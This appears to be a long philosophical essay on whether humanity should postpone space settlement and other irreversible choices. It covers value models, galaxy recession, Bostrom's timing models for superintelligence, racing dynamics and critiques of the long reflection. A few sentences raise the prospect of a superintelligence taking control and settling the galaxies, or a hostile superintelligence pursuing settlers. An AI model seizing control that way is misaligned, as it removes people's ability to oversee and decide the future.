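
The mathematical model behind this treats the value of the future as a product of several factors. Suppose there are five, such as how much of the universe people use and how well digital minds live, each scored from 0 to 1. A society that scores 0.7 on all five achieves only about 17 per cent of the attainable value (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), even though it seems to have done quite well. Raising one factor to 1 would increase this to 24 per cent. The society would need about 0.87 on every factor to achieve half the value, and about 0.98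 to achieve 90 per cent.

One low score can also make the product low even when the other scores are high. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six scores, five between 0.87 and 0.99 and one of 0.03. The scores average 0.78, but their product is about 0.02. They also consider five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The product then averages about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

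Multiplication is clearly right for some factors, because the number of minds does not matter if they feel nothing. It is less clearly right for equality, since a happy but very unequal society would seem to keep much of its value even if inequality is bad in itself.

The chance of success also depends on whether the issues are independent. Suppose each of five issues has a 70 per cent chance of going perfectly, and any failure ruins everything. If the issues are independent, the chance that all five go well is again 17 per cent. If they all depend on whether the society thinks carefully before acting, it could be as high as 70 per cent. This affects the case for waiting because the same period of study might improve several factors at once. Raising all five scores from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the product from 17 to 59 per cent.

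A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay on the EA Forum, objected that a very fragile future would stay bad whatever anyone did. If a hundred factors each score 0.7, their product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Raising every score to 0.9 would make the product far larger, but still less than 0.003 per cent of the attainable value. The commenter preferred protecting futures that were already likely to turn out well, for example by preventing a strange permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replied that the objection works for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that people could still make a difference where society had got everything else right. Nobody knows how many factors there are, so we can't use the model to estimate how much a delay would gain.

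### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

How much an early choice loses also depends on the moral view used to measure the loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best on that view, and "easygoing" if many do. The view behind the hedonium plan is very fussy. On that view, the value of resources is proportional to their quantity. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. For a future to come close to the best, nearly all the matter would also have to go to the best use or something almost as good.

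Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others. One piece of evidence is a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds nobody has built. But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a group that chose a slightly wrong design early could lose most of what it wanted.

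On some views that put an upper limit on value, one flourishing solar system already achieves most of the value possible, so an early mistake about distant galaxies would lose little. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views with an upper limit still make a near-best future hard to achieve. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is still roughly proportional to the resources it uses.

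The limit might instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Suppose that goods and bads have separate limits of equal size, and that one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on goods. Then one miserable solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on bads. Even if people settled all 10²² solar systems in the affectable universe and only one went badly, the future would have less than half the attainable value.

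A view that subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit can avoid this. But then a million galaxies of happiness could exactly cancel the suffering in other galaxies, and adding one pleasant solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe. A commenter on the Forum proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, which removes the sudden jump. MacAskill agreed that it did, but thought this view would probably favour human extinction because it sets no limit on how bad a future can be.

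These problems for easygoing views are serious, but fussy views have serious problems too. If value is proportional to the quantity of resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems wrong. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described people who would be satisfied if their own corner of the universe went well and nothing morally repugnant happened elsewhere, and said that such views were "not totally doomed". Someone who holds such a view would object to the hedonium plan mainly because it converts all the matter, including Earth. But she would have little reason to hurry, since a late start would still achieve most of what she cares about.

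Someone who is unsure between these views needs a way to compare them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who gives equal credence to three views, one that values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 of the best future and two that value it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which makes that utopia look fairly close to the best. But this averaging assumes that the best future matters equally on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under that assumption, the discovery would have cut the unlimited view's weight in everyday choices to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods they prefer give the unlimited view more influence over choices among good futures, so they conclude that an uncertain person should be fairly fussy too.

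### Futures worse than nothing

Some futures would be worse than an empty universe, but factors that run from 0 to 1 can't multiply to a value below zero. If the group misreads the minds it has built and they suffer, the factor for their experience might be −0.7. With the other four factors at 0.7, the future is worth about −0.17. If the group then spreads to more galaxies and raises the factor for size from 0.7 to 1, that value falls to −0.24. More efficient computers would make the future worse in the same way.

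Moorhouse said in the discussion thread that the series leaves out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they are unlikely or unimportant. In draft work, MacAskill gives bads such as suffering about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much, a one-in-eleven chance that the minds will suffer as intensely as the group hopes they will be happy cancels the plan's expected value. If it counts four times as much, a one-in-five chance does. Leaving the galaxies empty for now avoids that risk, as long as nobody worse takes them in the meantime.

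Moorhouse also warned that a small fraction of the best feasible value is not necessarily a bad result. A future with a hundred-thousandth of that value could still be far better than the present world, and all the joy in it would be real.

### Whether copies are enough

MacAskill's *The Saturation View*, a draft published by Forethought in April 2026 that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, gives another reason to doubt the hedonium plan. It compares two worlds of equal size, one where very different people all lead excellent lives and one where everyone is an exact copy of the happiest of those people. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but almost every theory of population ethics implies that the world of copies is better.

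Raising everyone in the varied world to the happiest person's level of welfare would make that world better. Replacing them all with copies of that person would then leave the welfare levels unchanged. On most theories, only these levels matter, so the world of copies is as good as the improved world and better than the original.

On the saturation view, each additional similar experience adds less value. MacAskill imagines a map of every possible kind of experience. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, and each spot has a maximum brightness. In his simplest example, the map has nine regions, and a region that receives *x* units of welfare has a value of *x*/(*x* + 1). One unit gives 0.5 and three give 0.75, but no amount gives 1. Copies of a single life can light at most six regions, so their value stays below 6, while a varied population can get close to 9.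 In the full theory, one kind of experience lights only a tiny part of the map, and approaching the maximum might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life. Galaxies filled with copies of one happy mind would achieve almost none of the possible value.

The saturation view strengthens the argument of *No Easy Eutopia*. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill notes that a future of joyful and very diverse lives could still miss most of the possible value if all of them were based on human lives. The view sets a limit on value, and adding more lives of the same kind cannot bring the total close to it. The view still allows a small start, because a second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first. Converting one galaxy would therefore lose little. The main loss would come from using up the matter that other kinds of life would have needed.

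The view also makes the value of a plan depend on what exists elsewhere. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times. A reader objected that nothing people did could then make the world better. The draft accepts that this may be the case. MacAskill leans towards a version that uses infinitely small quantities, so that new happy lives would still count, but only to break ties. People can never observe most of the universe, so they might never find out whether their choice mattered as more than a tie-breaker.

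He thinks the strongest argument against the view is what it implies about very bad worlds. If suffering also has diminishing effects, adding more of it to a universe that already contains enough similar suffering does almost no further harm. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that, under this view, it could even be good to send infinitely many blissful people to eternal torment so that one person could eat an M&M, as long as enough similar bliss and torment already existed. A group that trusted the view could take the risk of creating miserable minds much too lightly.

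Others doubt that variety is valuable in itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the copies to the varied world makes some lives worse and none better. MacAskill replies that most people would choose a long life of varied joys over endless repetitions of their best moment, even though most of its moments would be less good. Another reader suggested that good relationships may need people who differ. In that case, communities would be better than clones even on a theory that only adds up welfare, and it is not obvious that many copies of an improved Earth would be a bad future.

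Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that no planner can map out which lives are good, because people work out what is worth caring about by living their own lives. If so, learning this depends more on trying different lives than on studying them in advance. Anyone who delayed the decision would then need to let people try new ways of living in the meantime, on a scale small enough to leave most of the galaxies untouched.

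## What it costs to settle space later

If people leave the galaxies untouched while they try out different ways of living, they lose whatever they could have done with those galaxies in the meantime. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster alone, a collection of galaxies that includes ours and contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at a time. If each of them lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

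This estimate assumes that simulated people have experiences, which perhaps nobody can establish. Bostrom therefore made a second estimate that counted only biological humans and assumed ten billion of them per star. On that estimate, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. He thought the exact numbers did not matter as long as they were huge.

He also assumed that the lives would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably give its inhabitants at least tolerable conditions. But it might not choose to, in which case delay would prevent harm.

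Bostrom argued that total utilitarians should put safety before speed, though he admitted that these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support. An existential catastrophe, which would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, would waste nearly all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, since ten million years is one per cent of a billion. The estimate doesn't depend on how many lives a galaxy can hold, because a smaller number would reduce the losses from delay and catastrophe by the same proportion.

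### How fast galaxies pass out of reach

While we wait, stars burn up their fuel and galaxies move out of reach. The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal or probe that leaves later will reach fewer of them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the edge of the affectable universe is currently 16.5 billion light years away. Less than five per cent of the galaxies we can see are within it. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it.

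The limit of what we can reach moves inwards as we wait. On a map that shows galaxies at their present distances, light that leaves next year will get about one light year less far than light that leaves today. Taking one light year off a radius of 16.5 billion light years removes about one part in 5.5 billion of the volume. This is close to the yearly loss of one part in five billion that Ord gave in *The Precipice* (2020). With about 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, that is around four galaxies a year, but Ord thinks the relative loss is what matters.

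At that rate, people who waited a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and those who waited 50 million years would lose one per cent. Ord commented in 2026 on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online post about human flaws that might make irreversible decisions about the long-term future go wrong. He said that he would ideally allow thousands of years for reflection, and that people have at most millions of years before they start to lose "appreciable fractions of the future".

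Including the fuel that stars burn makes little difference. Bostrom's rule of ten million years for each percentage point implies a loss of about one part in a billion a year, which is five times Ord's figure but still very slow. Gravity also binds the Milky Way to 54 other galaxies, so the expansion of space will not carry them out of reach. In about 150 billion years, they will be the only ones that anyone starting from here could reach.

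Ord's figures come from the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. He warns that some evidence casts doubt on this model and that the limits might not apply if a very different one replaced it. The limits are also for travel at the speed of light, so a slower probe would reach fewer galaxies, however early it left.

### How long a small improvement is worth waiting for

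We can compare these losses with what people might gain by waiting. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future if it commits itself now, and an 11 per cent chance if it first spends some time on inquiry. For simplicity, count every other future as worthless. If a fraction *L* of the attainable value disappears during the wait, waiting is better as long as

0.11(1 − *L*) > 0.10.

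The two sides are equal when *L* is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If receding galaxies were the only loss, *L* would take about 480 million years to reach that value.

Suppose that each year of waiting also carries a 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The chance of surviving *t* years is 0.9999*ᵗ*, which falls to 10/11 after about 950 years. By then, only about one five-millionth of the galaxies would have moved out of reach. The risk of catastrophe therefore sets the limit on waiting, which is about half a million times shorter than the loss of galaxies alone would allow.

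| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Longest worthwhile wait if the chance rises from 10% to 11% | Longest worthwhile wait if it rises from 10% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 years | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 95 years | 690 years |
| 0.01% | 950 years | 6,900 years |
| 0.001% | 9,500 years | 69,000 years |
| None (receding galaxies only) | 480 million years | 3.5 billion years |

The galaxies lost by waiting would matter as much as the risk of catastrophe only if that risk fell to about one in five billion per year. A society that wanted more time to think should therefore try to make itself safer first. If it cut the risk to a tenth of its earlier level, it could wait ten times as long.

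The results are sensitive to the probabilities, which nobody knows, and they depend on the assumption that every other future is worthless. If each of those futures is instead worth a fifth as much as a near-best one, acting now is worth 0.28 and waiting is worth 0.288 before any losses. The gain from waiting is then less than 3 per cent, which at a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent justifies a wait of only about 280 years.

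The relevant risk is the additional risk that comes from waiting to settle space. If settlers would face the same danger as people on Earth, waiting adds no risk. People on other planets would probably survive an asteroid that hit Earth, but they might not survive a hostile superintelligence that could follow them. A few settlements around nearby stars might also provide much of the available protection while leaving most galaxies untouched.

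In the table, the improvement arrives all at once at the end of the wait. If it comes gradually, people can apply the earlier stopping rule year by year. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises in a later paper, applies this reasoning to superintelligence. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. By the same rule, a society with a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future and a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent should continue its inquiries as long as each year adds more than 0.001 percentage points to that chance, which is a low threshold.

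### The cost to people now alive

So far we have counted it as a loss when a possible person never exists. Someone with a person-affecting view would not, because on that view we should care about people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with this view should care about speed as well as safety, because people now alive may die before advanced technology can save them.

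In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says he thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill her immediately, but without it she will probably die within months or years. She might wait for a better surgeon, but she could die before one arrives. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

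His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

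which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

People could also launch later, after safety research had reduced the risk. In Bostrom's second model, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year before the launch, while the risk falls by a fixed proportion. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of survival by about two points. These two effects almost cancel, and the best delay is only about eight months.

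In the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is 9.4 years if the starting risk is 50 per cent. If safety research is faster and halves the risk every year, the best delay falls to 3.9 years, because the danger soon becomes small. If research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately even at a risk of 95 per cent, but never to launch at 99 per cent. Long delays are best only when the risk is very high and research reduces it fairly slowly.

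Bostrom also considers that safety researchers could probably learn much faster once they had a system capable of general intelligence to study, then slow down after solving the easier problems. In one scenario, where such a system is five years away and the starting risk is 20 per cent, the best pause once it is available is about nine months. If people could choose how fast to build it, they would do best to skip the five years and launch 1.3 years from now. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

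Old or very ill people have more reason to want an early launch than healthy young people, who can wait for a safer one. Bostrom does not claim that his models justify any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could drive research into secret military programmes, or a short moratorium could become a permanent ban.

The models also assume that medicine will improve little without superintelligence. Some readers have objected that people could use narrower AI systems to develop better treatments, and to reason and cooperate better, without building one system that can do everything. If these tools raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 400, the acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 71 per cent. Bostrom partly agrees. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that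 age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years. But he doubts that weaker AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. Weaker systems might also make it easier to build terrible weapons. If only a superintelligence could control these weapons, the slower path might be dangerous too.

Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves aside the impersonal question, which includes the interests of everyone who might exist in future. It therefore doesn't show whether humanity should wait before deciding how to use the galaxies. The benefits in his models come mainly from medicine, so a society could extend people's lives without leaving the solar system and still postpone distant settlement. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, about half of the people alive at the start of a 950-year wait would live to its end.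 Decisions about medicine and settlement become harder to separate if a superintelligence built for its medical benefits might take control and settle the galaxies itself.

### When someone else can go first

In the example of the valley, waiting for the survey was worth 25 and building the dam at once was worth 20, assuming nobody else could build it. Suppose instead that there is a probability *r* that a rival will seize the valley during the wait, leaving the government with nothing. Waiting is then worth 25(1 − *r*), so the government should build at once if *r* is above 20 per cent. If the government shares some of the rival's values, so that the rival's use of the valley would be worth 10 to it, it should wait as long as *r* is below a third.

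A race can make both sides act too early. Each government might prefer that they both wait for the survey, but build anyway because it fears that the other will. Similarly, a country that renounced space settlement on its own would not keep the galaxies empty if another country could take them.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how such a race might affect the settlers themselves. They travel from star to star, building up resources at each stop and then sending out more ships. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled systems, so each one belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonies fall behind if they stay to enjoy what they have. After many generations, the frontier belongs to the descendants of settlers who used their resources to travel at the fastest pace they could sustain.

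The frontier in this model is extremely wasteful. A colony uses its resources to launch huge numbers of ships, and on average only one survives to found another colony. Toughness matters so much that a million ships may be as valuable as a trillion that penetrate only half as well.

Hanson's conclusion holds only if settlers' values differ or change, colonies act independently and the process continues for a long time. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, points out that his settlers make short journeys, so they go through many generations. If people instead sent probes directly to distant galaxies, there would be few generations and much less time for selection to change the settlers. But the first launches would matter more, since they could decide at once who got most of the galaxies.

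Even in a race, leaving as early as possible may not be best. Hanson found two cases in which settlers shaped by competition would stay at home until their economy's growth slowed. A faster probe can also overtake one that left earlier. Over a billion light years, a probe that is one part in a million faster can leave about a thousand years later and arrive at the same time. This isn't possible if the first probe is already too close to the speed of light for another to be that much faster. An early start is also much harder to overcome on the shorter trips to nearby stars.

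A cautious society might send probes to claim systems in distant galaxies and leave them unused until it had decided what to do with them, then send the probes instructions by radio. This would leave open how the systems are used, but it would largely settle who decides. It would also work only if the probes kept following the society's instructions and could defend what they had claimed.

If a rival would take all the galaxies and waste them, we can include its launch in the break-even calculation as a catastrophe. With a one per cent chance of such a launch each year, an improvement from 10 to 11 per cent would justify waiting only nine and a half years. The wait could be longer if the rival would leave some galaxies for others or make fairly good use of those it took.

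In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". If all the powers able to launch probes agreed to wait and could verify that the others were complying, none would need to hurry out of fear of the rest. An agreement on Earth would not bind alien civilisations, though. Bostrom notes that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled significant parts of it before we arrive.

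## The proposal to postpone the largest decisions for centuries

The best-known proposal for waiting is the long reflection. MacAskill described it in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (January 2018). He starts from the moral errors of careful thinkers such as Aristotle, who was deeply committed to ethics and far ahead of his time on many issues, yet defended slavery on the grounds that some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill thinks people today are very probably making similar mistakes, which they could take with them if they settled the galaxy now.

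He proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then put off settling other star systems for a long time while it studied what is valuable. He imagined ten billion people working on this for 10,000 years, with far more intelligence and scientific knowledge than anyone has now. Part of the appeal was political, because people who disagree about the best future might still all support a period of inquiry and could start cooperating before they agreed on anything else.

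MacAskill compared the delay to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is one 100,000th of that time. The same share of an eighty-year life is about seven hours.

Other proposals range from centuries to millions of years. In September 2018, MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, which updates a 2019 agenda, gives perhaps tens of thousands. According to the EA Forum's article on the long reflection, Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, proposed thousands or millions of years in 2019, and Ord wrote of centuries or more in 2020. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) recommends many centuries. These figures are best read as how long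 it would be worth waiting if the questions took that long to answer. Nobody has a good way to forecast how long they will take.

Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute treated the long reflection as an open problem. They asked whether humanity is ever likely to face a situation that warrants one, how people should carry it out, and when someone should leave an irreversible decision to a better-informed generation whose values may differ from her own.

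### Ord's three phases

In *The Precipice*, Ord made the long reflection part of a larger plan. *What is existential security*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes the plan's three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving humanity's potential. Existential security means that existential risk is low and stays low. Even a very small yearly risk, if it never falls, makes an eventual catastrophe almost certain.

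The first phase would require a large reduction in existential risk. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, or about 0.18 per cent a year if every year is equally dangerous. For humanity to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.001 per cent, roughly 170 times lower. In *Investigating the Long Reflection* (2023), Yannick Muehlhaeuser does a similar calculation for the period until the last stars burn out, roughly 10¹⁴ years. Keeping the total risk to 0.1 per cent would require a constant yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁷, so he thinks it is more realistic to aim for a risk that keeps falling.

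Ord wants to prevent more than extinction. In a 2020 interview about the book, he also counted a civilisation stuck in a dystopia as an existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny would therefore fail the first phase even if it abolished nuclear weapons. Ord also said that people alive today need not decide whether their descendants should become something very different from humans, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Later generations could make that choice, though it would be important for them to make it well.

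In *The Precipice*, the ultimate aim of the reflection is a final answer about the best kind of future, but Ord does not think people have to wait for that answer before they act. Before each bold step that could lock in much of the future, they should be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of what they are aiming at. This standard applies to one decision at a time, so a society might be ready to settle one nearby star while it was still unsure whether to copy minds by the trillion.

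How well this standard protects the future depends on how precise the aim has to be. On easygoing moral views, being right about the broad shape may be enough. On fussy views, people could be right about the broad shape and still lose most of what they wanted, unless they kept the details open after taking the early steps. Ord also suggests minimising lock-in as a guiding principle, which would help keep those details open.

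MacAskill's 2022 version relies less on debate and more on trying things out. He wants a variety of societies to coexist, with fairly free migration between them, since where people move is some evidence of which societies are better to live in. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by politicians. He would also prevent any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the others, possibly by limiting the population of each country.

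### What Ord clarified in 2026

In July 2026, Dai argued in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that the name "long reflection" seems to imply that people mainly lack time to think. He thought they were also too flawed to use the time well. Ord replied in the comments that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing, and explained several points that his book had left vague.

Dai asked whether the period was meant to come before or after superintelligence. Ord said he had meant before, and thought MacAskill had too. He argued that building a superintelligence is risky, and that people do not have to take that risk to think about ethics. In an ideally managed world, he said, they would instead develop narrower and safer tools, like Wikipedia and theorem provers.

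MacAskill's early statements do not fit this very well. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he described a world where people had already learned to control advanced AI and had it running the economy. He said it would be reckless to tell such systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements and handed that role over only gradually, if at all. Critics therefore had some reason for assuming that the long reflection would come after superintelligence.

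Ord also said he did not want the inquiry to have a formal structure. Philosophers had none over the past three thousand years, and he credits a messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society with dramatic moral improvement in that time. An official procedure might make it easier to get stuck. The inquiry would include science as well as ethics, because people need to know what they could achieve and which routes involve irreversible steps.

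Most technology would continue to develop. People would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. They would wait until they were sure the risk was low, had found a safer version or had concluded that they could not avoid the risk. They could then adopt the ones they thought worthwhile before the reflection ended.

He admitted that telling people to remove every trap before they reflect is a simplification, because they would still be discovering traps as they reflected. He expects most of these to develop slowly enough that people can learn about them and avoid them. Dai is less confident and thinks humanity can become secure only after it has largely corrected its flaws, since a society that was safe from everything else could still take a wrong turn early on or stop reflecting too soon out of overconfidence.

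### Whether safety can come first

Stocker (2020) had already criticized the order of the phases in the year the book appeared, arguing in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity cannot reach safety without first making the kind of choice the reflection is meant to examine. His clearest case is nuclear war. The danger comes mainly from politics, so eliminating it might take a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Establishing either would be a momentous decision about how people should live, and later generations might not be able to undo it.

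The same difficulty affects the people who do the reflecting. MacAskill thought they might have enhanced minds, but whether to enhance human minds is one of the questions they are supposed to answer. They might also need much longer lives, because a reflection of 10,000 years would otherwise require some 500 generations to make sacrifices for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the Pyramids. But Stocker thinks they should also reflect on whether to extend lives that far before anyone does so.

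Ord's definition of catastrophe includes permanent tyranny, so accepting one to escape extinction would not count as reaching safety. The definition does not show that a better route exists. In *The Precipice*, he guessed that the world could become secure with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He warned that a world government with a single point of control could lead to permanent totalitarianism.

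Safety measures differ in how hard they are to reverse. States can leave an arms-control treaty, but a power that has the only nuclear weapons would be hard to remove. If treaties and similar measures could reduce the yearly risk from 0.18 to 0.01 per cent, it would be worthwhile to wait up to about 950 years, on the earlier assumptions, where waiting raises the chance of a near-best future from 10 to 11 per cent. People could use those centuries to consider more permanent arrangements. But a treaty that states can leave gives less lasting protection, and reducing the risk to one in 100,000 a year may be impossible without giving something up permanently. The EA Forum's article reports the view that such trade-offs are everywhere, so planning for two separate stages makes no sense. Ord partly accepts this when he admits that the order is a simplification.

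Stocker also doubts that people would see the faults of the society that made their reflection possible. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. If a future society had reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI programs, its philosophers would be under pressure to conclude that such programs do not matter. This is a danger, but thinkers sometimes resist such pressure. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill mentions Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who argued for women's right to vote against the common sense of their time.

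Finally, there may be no single best way of life to discover, because some good values exclude others. Ord allows for this in *The Precipice*. If views never converged, he would look for the future that best reconciled the remaining views.

### Small changes that add up

Hanson objected in 2021 to the amount of control that a long reflection would need. He argued that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices by different people rather than from a few large decisions. When these choices push in the same direction, they can add up within a few decades to a change that is extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks such coordination could fairly be called "world government".

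He also worried about how the period would end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values might come to see that world as ideal. If they could leave it only by a strong consensus, a small group could keep everyone there forever.

Ord says this criticism attacks a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technologies and choices until people had proved them safe or finished reflecting. Under Ord's version, people could go on inventing things, moving around and founding new communities, so the world would not stand still.

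It does not fully answer the point about small changes. Suppose parents can select embryos, and most of them choose children who are slightly more agreeable than average. Each choice is a small change, but after twenty generations people might be much less willing to challenge authority and have no wish to change back. They would then have settled part of the future without deciding to. To forbid such choices, a government would need the control over private life that Hanson feared.

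In an EA Forum discussion of Hanson's post, one reader suggested that a long reflection could permit changes that are very hard to reverse, if they were reversible in principle. Another replied that if reversal can be arbitrarily difficult, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. That goes too far, since nobody could bring back a probe that left a century ago at almost the speed of light. Ord's examples, superintelligence and the settlement of the galaxy, would be nearly as hard to reverse. A ban limited to a short list like his would be much easier to enforce than a general one, but it would not cover many gradual changes.

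Hanson's worry about endless reflection may be easier to deal with. Muehlhaeuser suggests that the parties agree in advance on what to do if they never reach a common view, such as dividing resources between groups by a fixed rule or holding a vote. They could also set a date for this, but nobody knows which date would be right. He would therefore also measure how much people were still changing their minds in response to new information and arguments, and continue reflecting for as long as they were.

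Both ideas would change how people behave. Groups that liked the delay could pretend to be undecided, and a group that expected to do well from the final division would have less reason to listen to others.

### Whether good thinking needs a changing world

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), a post by the EA Forum writer Larks, discusses a harsher version of the plan, in which governments restrict economic growth as well as space settlement. Larks accepts that this may not be what MacAskill intended, but thinks future generations might carry out the plan that way. Larks argues that these restrictions could make people worse at thinking.

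The argument is that practical consequences correct people's beliefs. A tribe whose beliefs become too destructive can no longer hunt enough food, and a company that misunderstands its customers loses money. Without such pressures, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe, made the believer look good or helped a group to demand resources. In an economy that did not grow, people could become richer only at one another's expense, so they would put their effort into arguing that they deserved more, and what looked like moral debate would often be propaganda. Larks mentions Japan's long period of isolation, which produced no great intellectual advance that Larks knows of.

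Migration might not be a sufficient check either. A pleasant society could have no children and take in adults from a slightly less pleasant one that has many. Migration figures would make the first society look better, although it could not survive without the second. If countries had a maximum population, as MacAskill suggests they might, the most attractive ones might also have to turn people away.

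Larks is probably right that practical work teaches useful habits, such as following a chain of logic and staying open to new arguments. But success in war and trade is poor evidence of moral insight, since slave-owning empires won wars and slave plantations made money. Ord's version of the proposal would also let medicine, engineering and commerce continue, so people would still have plenty of practical work to learn from.

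Growth would eventually reach a limit if nobody could leave the solar system. If energy use grew by two per cent a year, it would be about 400 million times higher after a thousand years and would equal the Sun's entire output after roughly 1,500. The economy could therefore keep growing during a reflection of a few centuries, but if the reflection lasted 10,000 years, the energy supply would probably be nearly constant for most of that time. People can become better off without using more energy, but Larks's objection is still much stronger against the longer proposals.

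A reader of the post suggested that the delay might also change how people form their values. Many people become dedicated altruists because they are desperate about some problem in the world. If humanity had already dealt with its most urgent problems, fewer people would form their values this way, and people might reach different conclusions. The reader did not claim that those conclusions would be worse.

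### Stopping people who will not wait

Any group able to leave early could end the reflection for everyone. Stocker argues that this would make the reflection collapse. The first group to reach the galaxy might gain so much that leaving early would be in its own interest. Once others realised this, they would expect someone to break the agreement and have less reason to keep it themselves.

The agreement can still hold if every group would rather wait and is confident that the others will. It fails if one group would go first even if it were sure the others would wait, and it becomes more fragile as the number of groups increases. If a hundred groups can launch probes and each has an independent one per cent chance of doing so during the reflection, there is only about a 37 per cent chance that none of them will. Someone would probably need the power to stop launches by force. Stocker thinks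 this would take authoritarian institutions, which are also the kind of thing people were supposed to reflect on first.

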